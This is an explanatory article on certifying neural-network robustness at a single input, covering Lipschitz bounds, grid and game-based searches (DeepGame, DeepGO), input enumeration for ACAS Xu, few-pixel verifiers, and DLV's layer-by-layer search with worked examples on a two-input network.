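# Certifying a neural network's robustness at a single input: layer-by-layer methods and their computational cost

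## What does it mean to certify a network at a single input?

A pointwise robustness certificate is a proof that a neural network makes the same decision for every input within a stated distance of one given input. The given input might be a photograph of a stop sign, and the distance a limit on how much each pixel's value may change. If the proof is correct, the network gives every image within that limit the same label as the original. The proof covers only that network, input and distance, so a second photograph of the same sign needs its own proof. A verifier is a program that searches for such proofs.

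Research on certification grew out of a discovery about image classifiers. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) looked for the smallest change to a correctly classified image that would alter the network's answer. They found a barely visible change for every network and every sample they tried, and called the altered images adversarial examples.

Testing with random noise gives little warning of small changes designed to cause errors. On handwritten digits, random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the images hard to read but left accuracy at 51%, while designed changes of about 0.06 reduced it to zero. Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, proved that the gap between a linear classifier's tolerance of random noise and its tolerance of the worst change grows with the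 square root of the number of input values.

A targeted search that finds no adversarial example is not conclusive either, because a different search might find one. A proof of robustness would rule that out. In *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints* (2016), Bastani, Vytiniotis and colleagues retrained a network on adversarial examples produced by one search algorithm. The network then appeared more robust when measured with that algorithm, but not when measured with a more accurate one.

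### Layers, scores and the margin

A feed-forward network is a chain of layers. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kroening and colleagues, 2018) describes the standard form, in which each neuron computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant (the bias) and applies an activation function. The most common activation function is the ReLU, which returns its argument if that is positive and zero otherwise. The last layer has no activation function. It produces one score for each class, and the network's decision is the class with the highest score.

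Weighted sums are linear, so all the nonlinearity in such a network comes from the ReLUs. An activation region is a set of inputs on which every ReLU's argument stays on the same side of zero, which makes the whole network linear there. A neuron is unstable in a neighbourhood if its argument can be positive at some inputs there and negative at others. A stable neuron poses no difficulty, since its output either equals its argument throughout the neighbourhood or is zero throughout.

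The margin at any input is the score of the class the network chose at the original input, minus the highest score of any other class. As long as the margin is positive, the network's decision stays the same.

### The neighbourhood and the property

"Within a stated distance" depends on how distance is measured, usually with one of three norms. The L1 norm adds up the absolute changes to all coordinates, the L2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance, and the L∞ norm is the largest change to any single coordinate. On an image of 784 pixels, an L∞ radius of 0.1 lets every pixel change by 0.1 at once. An L1 radius of 0.1 limits the total change, so if one pixel changes by 0.1, no other pixel can change. Bastani and colleagues used an L∞ radius of 20 on the usual pixel scale from 0 to 255. Whether the chosen neighbourhood suits the application is a separate question.

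Let f(x) be the class that the network assigns to input x, and let r be the radius. The network is pointwise robust at x if

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ r.

An adversarial example is an x′ within the radius for which the equation fails. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) uses an equivalent condition that is better suited to computation. It requires the smallest margin between the predicted class's score and any other score, over the whole neighbourhood, to be above zero. Conventions differ on ties, which matters only when the smallest margin is exactly zero. Fawzi and colleagues count a tie as a changed decision, and so does the worked example below.

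The definition does not refer to the true class. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) points out that if the network is confidently wrong at x, a certificate guarantees that it remains wrong throughout the neighbourhood. Accuracy does not imply robustness either. Fawzi and colleagues describe a linear classifier that separates images of vertical lines from images of horizontal lines without error, but it relies on a faint difference in overall brightness, so a barely visible shift in brightness is enough to flip its answer.

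The name "pointwise robustness" has been used for both the property and a related number. *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2016), which introduced a layer-by-layer search, calls the property "safety", gives "pointwise robustness" as another name for it, and credits the notion to Fawzi and colleagues and to Bastani and colleagues. Fawzi and colleagues define, for each input, the L2 length of the smallest change that flips the classifier's sign. Bastani and colleagues do use the phrase, but for the smallest radius at which robustness fails. *A Game-Based Approximate Verification of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (Wu, Wicker and colleagues, 2018) applies the phrase to the property, traces it back to Szegedy and colleagues, and calls the number the maximum safe radius. Some authors prefer "local robustness" for the property.

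### A fixed radius, the largest radius, and averages

The maximum safe radius is the distance from the input to the nearest adversarial example. Knowing it settles whether the network is robust at any given radius. A certificate at radius r shows that the maximum safe radius is at least r (strictly more, when ties count as failures), and an adversarial example at distance d shows that it is at most d. A verifier that gives only a yes-or-no answer at a fixed radius can still be used to estimate the maximum safe radius by bisection: try a radius, halve the remaining interval according to the answer, and repeat. Each step requires a full run of the verifier.

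Other robustness measures average over a data distribution instead of describing a single input. Fawzi and colleagues average the smallest decision-changing perturbation over all inputs. Bastani and colleagues define two statistics from the per-input radius ρ. Adversarial frequency is the probability that ρ is at most ε for a randomly drawn input. Adversarial severity is the average of ρ among inputs where ρ is at most ε, and a smaller value is worse because the adversarial examples are closer. These measures help to compare networks, but they don't show whether the decision on a particular image is secure, since a network with a low adversarial frequency can still fail at that image.

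### What a verifier can answer

A verifier receives a network, an input and a radius, and its run can end in four ways. It may certify the neighbourhood, or it may produce an adversarial example, which anyone can confirm by running the network on it once. It may also return "unknown" because its analysis was too coarse to decide, or run out of time. Neither of these last two outcomes shows whether the network is robust at the input, though more time can help only after a timeout.

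Papers that use logic solvers report the first two outcomes with the labels SAT (satisfiable) and UNSAT (unsatisfiable). The solver looks for an adversarial example, so SAT means that one exists and UNSAT means that none does, as *FAME* (2026) explains for its own queries. This can look backwards to a newcomer because UNSAT is the desired result. The results tables in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) use these labels and list run times next to the verdicts.

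A verifier is sound if it never certifies a neighbourhood that contains an adversarial example. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always answers "unknown" is sound. A verifier is complete if, given enough time, it always either certifies the neighbourhood or produces an adversarial example. Brau and colleagues define completeness as returning a counterexample whenever the network is not robust. For a verifier that always finishes, the two definitions are equivalent, because finishing without a counterexample proves that the network is robust.

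Incomplete verifiers are useful because any positive lower bound on the smallest margin is enough to certify an input, even if the exact value is unknown. If the smallest margin is 0.5 and a quick calculation shows only that it is at least 0.1, the certificate is as valid as one from an exact method. But if the calculation gives a lower bound of −0.3, it doesn't show whether the input is robust, so the input goes uncertified even though it is robust.

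Researchers summarise performance on a whole test set with certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and the verifier certifies at a fixed radius. Suppose a network classifies 950 of 1,000 test images correctly, and a verifier certifies 700 of those, finds adversarial examples for 150 and leaves 100 undecided. Certified accuracy is 70%, while the true robust accuracy, the share of images that are both correctly classified and robust, is between 70% and 80%. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) likewise treats the share that a verifier certifies as a lower bound on the true share. A low certified accuracy may therefore result from a fragile network or a weak verifier.

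### A network small enough to solve by hand

Consider a network with two inputs, x1 and x2, and two classes, A and B. Its hidden layer has two neurons:

z1 = x1 + x2, h1 = ReLU(z1)

z2 = x1 − x2, h2 = ReLU(z2)

Class A has a constant score of 2.5 and class B has a score of h1 + h2, so the margin of A is 2.5 − h1 − h2. The given input is (0, 0), where the margin is 2.5 and the decision is A. The neighbourhood is the L∞ ball of radius r, which is the square where both coordinates lie between −r and r.

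| Input (x1, x2) | z1 | z2 | h1 | h2 | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.5 |
| (−1, 0) | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 2.5 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 1.5 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| (1, 1) | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0.5 |
| (1.25, 0) | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 0 |

Both neurons are unstable for every positive r, and the rows of the table are only samples. A proof has to cover the whole square. ReLU(z) is the larger of 0 and z, so the sum of two ReLUs is the largest of the four totals that arise from taking either 0 or the argument from each neuron: 0, z1, z2 and z1 + z2. Written in terms of the inputs,

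h1 + h2 = max(0, x1 + x2, x1 − x2, 2·x1).

Each of the four expressions is the formula for h1 + h2 in one activation region. None of them can exceed 2r inside the square, and h1 + h2 equals 2r at (r, 0), so its maximum is 2r and the smallest margin is 2.5 − 2r. At r = 1 the smallest margin is 0.5, which is positive, so the network is certified at this radius. The smallest margin reaches zero at r = 1.25, which is the maximum safe radius.

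The answer is also 1.25 under the L1 and L2 norms. An adversarial example must satisfy x1 ≥ 1.25 or x1 + |x2| ≥ 2.5, and (1.25, 0) is a nearest such point in all three norms.

### How fast the margin can fall

One further quantity turns a single evaluation of the network into a certificate. A function m has Lipschitz constant L if

|m(x) − m(y)| ≤ L · ‖x − y‖

for all inputs x and y, so that L bounds the change in output per unit of change in input. The smallest such L is the exact constant, and any larger number is also valid. If the margin at x is m(x), it cannot fall to zero at any distance below m(x)/L, and every radius below that quotient is safe. Brau and colleagues bound the vector of class scores instead of the margin, and their formula therefore divides by an extra factor, which depends on the norm, to allow for two scores that move towards each other.

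For the two-input network, the four expressions above show that the margin's exact constant in the L∞ norm is 2. If each coordinate moves by at most 1, then x1 + x2, x1 − x2 and 2·x1 each change by at most 2, and the step from (0, 0) to (1, 0) lowers the margin by exactly 2. The quotient 2.5/2 = 1.25 matches the maximum safe radius. This match depends on the starting point. At (−1, 0) the margin is again 2.5, so the guaranteed radius is again 1.25, but the nearest adversarial example, (0.75, 1.75), is 1.75 away. The two radii differ because the quotient equals the maximum safe radius only if the margin falls at its maximum rate all the way, and the margin is flat around (−1, 0).

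A large network has too many activation regions to list them all and find the exact constant. *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples* (2018) describes the usual shortcut, which is to multiply the constants of the layers. Under the L∞ norm, a linear layer's constant is the largest sum of absolute weights in any row of its weight matrix, and a ReLU's constant is 1. The hidden layer here has rows (1, 1) and (1, −1), so its constant is 2. The margin's weights on h1 and h2 are both −1, so its constant is also 2. The product is 4, twice the exact value, which reduces the guaranteed radius to 0.625. At r = 1 the calculation shows only that the margin is at least 2.5 − 4 = −1.5, so a verifier that relied on it would return "unknown" for an input that is robust.

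The loss occurs where the two layers meet. Within the square of radius 1, z1 reaches 2 only at (1, 1), where z2 is 0, and z2 reaches 2 only at (1, −1), where z1 is 0. The product is computed as if both happened at once. The loss gets worse with depth. *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, a 2024 textbook, gives a bound of this kind that grows exponentially with the number of layers, although the network may be much flatter near a particular input. If the estimate doubled at each of ten places where layers meet, the guaranteed radius would be about a thousand times smaller than the radius obtained from the exact constant.

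## How many points must an exhaustive search of the neighbourhood check?

The most direct way to certify an input is to run the network on every input in the neighbourhood and check whether the class ever changes. This is possible in principle for digital images, because each stored pixel has one of only 256 values. If pixel values are scaled to run from 0 to 1, an L∞ radius of 8/255 allows each pixel to change by at most 8 levels, so it can take up to 17 values (fewer if it is close to black or white). An image from MNIST, a standard dataset of handwritten digits, has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels and therefore up to 17^784 neighbours, or about 10^965. Even with a radius of one level, each pixel can take up to three values, which gives up to about 10^374 images.

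No computer can check every input on such a list. A practical search has to check many inputs with one evaluation or confine itself to neighbourhoods that contain few inputs.

### A grid and a Lipschitz constant

When inputs are continuous, any finite set of test points leaves infinitely many inputs untested. But dividing a test point's margin by a Lipschitz constant gives a distance within which the network's prediction can't change. A grid of test points therefore proves robustness if the regions within these distances together cover the neighbourhood. Wu and colleagues used this idea to prove a theorem about the maximum safe radius.

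Their grid consists of all inputs in the neighbourhood that differ from the original by an integer multiple of τ in every coordinate. Running the network on each of them gives the distance to the nearest adversarial example on the grid, which we can call the grid radius. It can't be smaller than the maximum safe radius, because every adversarial example on the grid is also in the neighbourhood.

The harder half of the proof shows that the grid radius is not much too large. The grid divides the space into cells with side τ, and every point of a cell lies within half the cell's diameter D of one of its corners. In n dimensions,

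D = n·τ under L1, √n·τ under L2, and τ under L∞.

Now assume that whenever a grid point keeps the original class, every input within D/2 of it does too. Take the nearest adversarial example in the neighbourhood and a grid point within D/2 of it. That grid point can't have the original class, so it is adversarial itself, and by the triangle inequality it is at most D/2 further from the original input. Hence

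grid radius − D/2 ≤ maximum safe radius ≤ grid radius.

Lipschitz constants supply a test for the assumption. Let m(g) be the margin at grid point g between its own class and the runner-up, and let L be the largest sum of that class's constant and the constant of any other class. The point passes if

L · D/2 ≤ m(g),

because the margin then stays at or above zero out to a distance of D/2. The smallest margin on the grid thus decides how fine the grid must be.

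If the decision boundary runs through the covered region, some grid point lies within D/2 of it, and the margin there is at most L · D/2. That point fails the test or at best meets its condition with equality. A finer grid doesn't help, because some grid point is always within half a cell of the boundary. Ties aside, the test can pass at every grid point only if the covered region contains no adversarial example, so a full pass is a certificate. If the neighbourhood does contain adversarial examples, the D/2 error bound needs some other proof of the assumption.

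### The two-input network on a grid

For the network from the first section, L is 2 in the L∞ norm, and the smallest margin on the square of radius 1 is 0.5, along the right-hand edge. A grid that includes this edge passes the test if L · τ/2 ≤ 0.5. With the exact constant 2, the step τ can be as large as 0.5, so the grid has five values per axis and 25 points. Multiplying the layers' constants gives a looser constant of 4, which reduces the largest allowed step to 0.25 and increases the grid to nine values per axis and 81 points.

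Both grids guarantee only that the margin is at least zero, which is not enough because a tie counts as a changed decision in the worked example. A step of 0.4 avoids this problem. The outermost points, at ±0.8, are half a step inside the edge, so the grid still covers the whole square, and the smallest margin at any grid point is 0.9.

| Constant L | Step τ | Points | Smallest margin on the grid | Guaranteed margin on the square |
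|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 25 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 81 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 25 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 2.5 | 0.5 |

The last row shows the first section's certificate, which uses a single evaluation at (0, 0) and requires the exact constant. A grid is worth evaluating only when the constant is too loose for one evaluation to suffice, as L = 4 is here.

### A gap at the edge of the ball

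The proof covers each point with the nearest corner of the grid cell that contains it, but the grid includes only corners inside the neighbourhood. For example, with an L∞ radius of 0.9 and a step of 1, the only grid point is the original input. It covers only inputs up to a distance of 0.5, not those between 0.5 and 0.9.

This can produce a false certificate. Take the two-input network with a radius of 1.4 and a step of 1.5. The only grid point is again (0, 0), and it passes the test with the exact constant, since 2 × 0.75 = 1.5 is below its margin of 2.5. But the adversarial example (1.25, 0) lies inside the neighbourhood, so a program that treated the pass as proof that the whole neighbourhood is safe would be unsound. The theorem's error bound still holds, because it guarantees only that the maximum safe radius is at least 1.4 − 0.75 = 0.65.

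A step that divides the radius exactly closes the gap under L∞, but may not under L2. For example, in two dimensions with radius 1 and step 1, the grid has five points, and the input (0.7, 0.7) is 0.76 away from the nearest of them, more than the covering distance of 0.71. Including every corner of every cell that touches the ball closes the gap for all three norms, but adds some points to check.

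### When the grid is too large to list

A grid with nine values per axis has 81 points in two dimensions and about 10^748 in 784. Wu and colleagues prove that their method's running time grows polynomially with the ratio of radius to step but exponentially with the number of input dimensions. Under the L2 norm, the error bound is half a cell's diameter, which also grows with the number of inputs. With 784 inputs it is 14 steps, so an error of at most 0.1 requires a step of about 0.007, less than two grey levels.

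Their tool, DeepGame, explores the grid selectively and reports an upper and a lower bound that approach each other as it runs. It first divides the input's coordinates into disjoint groups called features, for example by how strongly each pixel affects the network's output. It then treats the search as a game in which two players alternate. The first chooses a feature, and the second moves one coordinate in that feature up or down by one step. Play ends when the class changes or the image leaves the neighbourhood, and the result is the final image's distance from the original. If both players try to minimise this distance, its value under best play is the grid radius.

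Recasting the search as a game doesn't make it smaller. Wu and colleagues estimate that the game tree for small images has roughly 1000^20, or 10^60, nodes. But algorithms developed for games and route planning can return a useful result after searching only part of the tree.

Monte Carlo tree search supplies the upper bound. It repeatedly picks a promising position, adds the positions one move away, plays random moves from each until the game ends, and passes the results back up the tree to guide the next choice. Any adversarial example it finds gives a valid upper bound, and further search can only tighten it.

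DeepGame finds the lower bound with A*, a route-planning algorithm that always extends the path with the smallest sum of distance covered and estimated distance remaining. DeepGame estimates the remaining distance as the current margin divided by L. The class can't change within that distance, so the estimate is never too high and A* never discards the shortest route. Once A* has explored every path up to a certain length without reaching an adversarial example, that length is a lower bound on the grid radius.

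The two bounds can stay far apart. For one MNIST image of a 4, after a few iterations the upper bound was 2.84 in the L2 norm, more than 200 times the lower bound of 0.012. Wu and colleagues describe 0.012 as a radius of absolute safety, but their theorem extends a bound on the grid radius to all inputs only after subtracting D/2, which is 14 steps for this image. Each tree-search iteration took minutes, and the A* iterations went from minutes to hours as the tree grew. With the number of iterations fixed, the gap widened as the search included more of the image's features.

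DeepGame can also test whether some part of the image is hard to attack, by having the first player try to make the distance large instead of small. A low value then means that an attacker can succeed with a small change, whichever feature the first player allows. The tool finds lower bounds for this version with alpha-beta pruning, which stops examining a feature once a reply shows it is no better for the first player than one already examined. On a photograph of a ship from CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour images, the upper bound fell from an L2 distance of 2.38 to 1.75 in three iterations. Beyond 1.75, all ten features could be attacked.

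The upper bounds are informative even when the lower bounds are weak, because each upper bound comes with an actual adversarial example. Wu and colleagues tested the network that won a traffic-light recognition competition, which takes images with 37,632 input values. They took 500 images that the network did not classify as green and made it classify all of them as green by altering an average of 3.23 pixels per image.

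### Lipschitz optimisation

A uniform grid places as many points in regions where the margin is large as in regions where it is small. In *Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees*, Ruan, Huang and Kwiatkowska (2018) use the values already computed to choose each new point. Their tool, DeepGO, finds the minimum and maximum of a function of the network's outputs over a box of inputs. For certification, this function is the margin.

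If the margin is known at two points in one dimension, we can draw a line downwards from each value towards the other point, with a slope K larger than the true Lipschitz constant. The margin can't fall below either line, so between the two points it can't be lower than the height at which they cross. With more points, the lines form a sawtooth below the margin's graph. DeepGO evaluates the network at the lowest tooth, which replaces that tooth with two shallower ones, and repeats this until the lowest tooth is within a chosen error of the smallest margin found so far.

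In the two-input network, suppose x2 is fixed at 0, x1 runs from −1 to 1, and K = 4. The margin is 2.5 at the left end and 0.5 at the right end, and the lines cross at x1 = 0.25 at a height of −2.5. Evaluating the network there gives a margin of 2 and raises the lower bound to −0.25. Two more evaluations, at −0.3125 and 0.8125, raise it to 0.3125, which is positive, so five evaluations certify the whole segment. With the same constant, a uniform grid of four points still allows a tie in the worst case, and a grid of five rules it out. The adaptive choice therefore saves no evaluations on this small problem, but it does when the margin is large over long stretches.

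For several inputs, DeepGO nests the searches. To evaluate one value of x1, it runs a complete search over x2, and each step of that search runs a complete search over x3, and so on. If every search takes five evaluations, two inputs take 25 and ten inputs take nearly ten million. The number of layers and neurons affects only how long each evaluation takes.

Ruan and colleagues tested DeepGO on six networks with two inputs each and up to 1,000 neurons, and it needed between 0.4 and 15.1 seconds on a laptop. Reluplex, a solver that reasons about every ReLU individually, timed out on four of the six in an earlier publication that used a more powerful machine. Two inputs are the most favourable case for DeepGO, though, and its image tests also varied only a few inputs. On digits reduced to 14 × 14 pixels, it let eight chosen pixels take any value and held the other 188 fixed. For one image of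 a 0, it showed that no setting of the eight pixels could bring the network's confidence below 74.36%, so the decision was safe against changes to those pixels, but the result does not cover changes to the other 188.

The successor tool, DeepAgn, extends the method to recurrent networks, which process sequences, and needs no access to a network's weights. Zhang, Ruan and colleagues (2023) report in *Model-Agnostic Reachability Analysis on Deep Neural Networks* that the running time still grows exponentially with the number of pixels allowed to change.

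The value of K is a second weakness. DeepGO can estimate K instead of deriving it from the weights. It takes the steepest slope between neighbouring points evaluated so far and multiplies it by a factor above 1. The estimate becomes large enough as the number of points goes to infinity, but a finite run may stop before then. In the example above, the slope between the two end points is 1, while the true maximum is 2. In an experiment with different fixed values, Zhang and colleagues found that K = 0.1 gave a false safe radius, while values of 1 or more gave the right one but took more iterations as K increased. Without a proven upper bound on the constant, a positive result from either tool is strong evidence of robustness but not a certificate.

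### Networks with few inputs

Plain enumeration works when the network has only a few inputs and the application can tolerate rounding them. The best-known case is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft that chooses among five pieces of advice, such as "weak left" or "strong right". Its designers computed a two-gigabyte table that scored each piece of advice, then replaced it with 45 small networks totalling 2.4 megabytes. Each network has five inputs: the distance and angle to the other aircraft, the other aircraft's heading, and the speeds of both aircraft.

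In *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization*, Jia and Rinard (2021) put a rounding layer in front of the network to move every input to the nearest value in the original table. The table has 32 distances, 41 values for each angle and 4 for each speed, so the network can receive only 32 × 41 × 41 × 4 × 4 = 860,672 different inputs. A single run through all of them can check any number of safety properties. It took 0.384 seconds for a network with five hidden layers of 50 neurons and 0.866 seconds for one with seven layers of 100.

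One such property requires the network to advise "strong left" throughout a small box of situations with an intruder nearby. Only 60 rounded inputs fall inside the box, and checking them took 0.002 seconds for either network. ReluVal, a verifier that analyses the network's internal computation, took 0.622 seconds for the smaller network and 171 seconds for the larger. Enumeration also uses the outputs of the program that will run, so it avoids the errors that arise when a verifier models the network with exact real numbers but the network computes with rounded ones.

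The proof applies only to the network with the rounding layer. Jia and Rinard argue that rounding does little harm, because earlier simulations had shown that looking up the nearest table entry gives effective advice. They trained their own networks because the original training data was not available, and they timed only this property. Rounding also means that a tiny change to an input near the border between two cells can change the advice, so certifying a single input requires checking every cell that its neighbourhood touches. With five inputs, there are usually few such cells.

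A single piece of advice covers only one moment of an encounter between two aircraft. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022) analyses the whole encounter. It rounds the aircraft's state instead of the network's inputs and works backwards from the unsafe states, which reduces the number of cases to check.

### Word substitutions

Text needs no rounding because words are already discrete. Suppose a classifier reads a 20-word sentence and the neighbourhood allows each word to be replaced by any of four listed synonyms. Each position has five options, so the neighbourhood contains 5^20 sentences, or about 9.5 × 10^13. If at most two words may change, it contains 1 + 20 × 4 + 190 × 16 = 3,121 sentences, which a computer can check one by one. The proof is exact for those sentences but doesn't cover synonyms missing from the list.

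### A few changed pixels

The same restriction helps with images. The L0 norm counts how many pixels differ, whatever the size of the change, so an L0 radius of 3 allows any three pixels to take any values. There are 80,007,984 ways to choose three pixels out of 784. With 256 values per pixel, each choice allows about 17 million images, for a total of about 1.3 × 10^15. Verifiers for this problem therefore enumerate only the sets of pixels, and use another method to bound the margin over the whole box of inputs that each set allows.

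The number of sets of pixels to check rises quickly with the size of the set. *Boosting Few-Pixel Robustness Verification via Covering Verification Designs* (Shapira, Wiesel and colleagues, 2024) gives 1.6 × 10^10 sets of four pixels, 2.4 × 10^12 of five and 3.2 × 10^14 of six. An earlier verifier, Calzone, reduced the work by checking larger blocks of pixels. If no change to a block of 50 pixels can alter the decision, then no change to any three of those pixels can either. The block contains 19,600 triples, so one successful proof covers all of them.

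The verifier then needs a collection of blocks that together contain every triple, which is called a covering design. The classic small example has seven points and seven blocks of three points each, and each of the 21 pairs appears in exactly one block. Dividing the number of triples among 784 pixels by the number in a block of 50 shows that at least 4,083 blocks are necessary. Real coverings use more because some triples fall in more than one block.

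Larger blocks require fewer proofs, but each proof is more likely to fail because more pixels can change at once. Calzone estimates the best block sizes by testing 400 random blocks of each size up to 99. When a block fails, the verifier covers it with smaller blocks and tries again. If a block fails when it contains only as many pixels as are allowed to change, an exact solver checks it, so the method is sound and complete. With five changed pixels, however, Calzone often reached its five-hour time limit.

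Shapira and colleagues attributed much of the delay to the coverings, which for five pixels were 8.4 times as large as the best-known theoretical minimum for blocks of equal size. Their verifier, CoVerD, allows blocks of different sizes, so it can start from very efficient geometric constructions that don't fit a 784-pixel image exactly. It removes the surplus points and keeps the remaining blocks, which differ in size. This made verifying robust images 2.8 times faster on average for four pixels and 5.1 times faster for five. CoVerD also certified some images against six changed pixels within 42 minutes.

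A covering built from blocks has to account for all the changed pixels at once. *FocusBranch* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) also allows cases that specify only some of them. With a budget of five pixels, a case might specify that two particular pixels change along with any three others. If a bound certifies that case, it covers all 79,396,460 five-pixel sets that contain the pair. There are only 306,936 pairs, so a verifier that could certify every pair would not have to check the 2.4 × 10^12 five-pixel sets individually. When the bound fails to certify a pair, FocusBranch specifies a third pixel, which produces 782 narrower cases.

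Computing the bound for each case takes little computation once the verifier has a linear function that never exceeds the margin. Each pixel can lower this function by a known maximum amount, so sorting these amounts gives the worst choice of pixels without trying the combinations. FocusBranch first samples cases of different kinds to estimate whether starting from blocks or from partly specified sets will be faster for the given image.

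Deng and colleagues tested 13 networks, most of them on 100 images each, with a limit of 30 minutes per image for all but the largest network. They first searched for adversarial examples and dropped every image for which one was already known. FocusBranch certified 99.8% of the remaining candidates for three changed pixels and 98.8% for four. For five pixels it certified 641 of 740 candidates (87%), while an improved version of CoVerD certified 375 and CoVerD itself certified 100. The 11 networks in the five-pixel test had 1,100 images in total, so FocusBranch's certified accuracy was 58%. For six pixels it certified 367 of 646 candidates (57%).

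## How does the layer-by-layer exhaustive search work, and what does it guarantee?

The grids in the previous section consist of inputs. Huang and colleagues had earlier proposed an exhaustive search that also changes values inside the network. Their tool, DLV (Deep Learning Verification), steps through a grid of values in one layer and checks whether the class changes. If it doesn't, DLV searches the next layer, with steps that should be at least as fine.

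The argument for searching hidden layers relies on the common view that an image classifier's layers gradually turn an image into a form in which a linear classifier can separate the classes. If this is right, changing one hidden neuron is more meaningful than changing one pixel, so searching over a few neurons may be enough. Huang and colleagues report that in networks with thousands of neurons per layer, they could often find an adversarial example quickly by considering only a dozen neurons.

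### Regions and manipulations

The activation of layer k is the list of values that its neurons output for a given input, and layer 0 is the input itself. Any such list determines the class, because the remaining layers can run from there. We can therefore ask about robustness at layer k in the same way as at the input. Let ηₖ be a region around the activation of x in layer k. The network N is safe at x for this region, written

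N, ηₖ ⊨ x,

if every activation in ηₖ leads to the same class as x. When k = 0 and the region is a ball around x, this is the definition of pointwise robustness from the first section.

Huang and colleagues assume that a human observer would give everything in the region the same class. People can check this for an image by looking at it, but they would first have to turn a list of hidden-layer values back into an image.

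The region contains infinitely many activations, so DLV searches it in steps called manipulations. A manipulation δₖ turns one activation into another by changing some or all of its coordinates. In principle, a user can design manipulations that imitate scratches or a poor camera angle. DLV's automatic manipulations are simpler. Each selected coordinate rises or falls by a fixed amount or stays the same, and at least one must change, so two coordinates allow 3² − 1 = 8 manipulations.

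Each manipulation also defines a box containing every activation whose coordinates lie between those of the manipulation's start and end. The manipulations available at an activation are valid if their boxes together surround it. In two dimensions, four diagonal steps, one into each quadrant, are enough to do this.

### Ladders and the covering condition

A ladder is a chain of manipulations that starts at the activation of x, never visits the same activation twice and stops when the next step would leave the region. In the two-input network from the first section, with a square of radius 1 and a step of 1, one ladder goes from (0, 0) to (1, 0) and then to (1, 1), where another step to the right would leave the square.

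Many attack programs follow a single such path, chosen by a fixed rule, and miss anything outside it. An exhaustive search needs a set of ladders that is complete and covering. The set is complete if it contains a continuation for every valid manipulation at every activation reached, so the ladders form a tree with no missing branches. It is covering if the boxes of all the steps together contain the whole region.

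If no step on any of these ladders changes the class, the network is safe with respect to the set of manipulations Δₖ:

N, ηₖ, Δₖ ⊨ x.

For the two-input network, the ladders in the square pass through nine points, whose coordinates are each −1, 0 or 1. The smallest margin at any of these points is 0.5, so the network is safe at (0, 0) with respect to unit steps.

### When the tested points are enough

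Theorem 1 relates the two notions of safety in the easy direction:

if N, ηₖ ⊨ x, then N, ηₖ, Δₖ ⊨ x for every set of manipulations Δₖ.

The proof is immediate, because the ladders visit only activations in the region. A certificate needs the opposite direction, from finitely many tested points to the whole region. Theorem 2 supplies it under a condition:

if N, ηₖ, Δₖ ⊨ x and every manipulation in Δₖ is minimal, then N, ηₖ ⊨ x.

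A manipulation from a to b is minimal if no pair of finer manipulations leads from a to some c and then to b, where c has a different class from both a and b. A minimal manipulation may change the class, but comparing its two ends reveals the change. It can't pass through another class and come back. So if both ends have the original class, everything in the manipulation's box does too. The boxes cover the region, so if this holds for every box, the whole region has one class.

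The difficulty is proving that a step is minimal, which requires knowing the class of every activation in its box. This is the original problem on a smaller region. In the two-input network, the unit steps within the square are minimal because the square contains no input of class B. We know this from the formula for the margin and could not have learned it from the nine evaluations.

The grid gives the right answer for this network at any radius that is a whole number of steps. The margin is 2.5 minus the largest of four linear expressions, so its lowest value on a square occurs at a corner, and the corners are grid points. The margin of a trained network seldom has such a simple form.

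Huang and colleagues acknowledge that computing minimal manipulations is impractical and that even checking whether a given set is minimal is generally intractable. A later survey by Huang and colleagues notes that a Lipschitz constant can guarantee minimality, which leads to the grid-step test in the previous section. The unit steps here (τ = 1) fail that test even with the exact Lipschitz constant, L = 2, because L · τ/2 = 1 is larger than the margin of 0.5 at (1, 0).

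### From one layer to the next

DLV's response to this difficulty is to carry the search into deeper layers. Let φₖ be the function that computes layer k from layer k − 1, and let ψₖ map activations of layer k back to layer k − 1. The regions must satisfy

ηₖ₋₁ ⊆ ψₖ(ηₖ),

so that mapping the later region back covers the earlier one. If ψₖ is the inverse of φₖ, the safety of the whole region ηₖ implies the safety of the whole region ηₖ₋₁.

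The manipulations must match as well. A manipulation in layer k − 1 is refinable in layer k if a sequence of manipulations there connects the activations that correspond to its start and end. When this holds for every valid manipulation in the earlier region, Δₖ is a refinement by layer. Theorem 3 then states that

if N, ηₖ, Δₖ ⊨ x, then N, ηₖ₋₁, Δₖ₋₁ ⊨ x.

So if a search of the deeper layer finds no class change, a search of the layer before it would find none either. DLV starts at a layer the user chooses and searches its region. If it finds a class change, it reports an adversarial example. Otherwise it declares the layer safe for that region and those manipulations, and continues to the next layer. The run ends at the output layer, at a layer the user specified, or at a time limit.

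To prove N, η₀ ⊨ x, DLV needs minimal manipulations in at least one layer. Theorem 2 would then prove the whole region safe in that layer, and the inclusion between regions would extend the proof back to the input. Theorem 3 doesn't remove this requirement, because it extends only the weaker statement about tested points back to earlier layers. Without minimal manipulations, searching a deeper layer can only add more test points.

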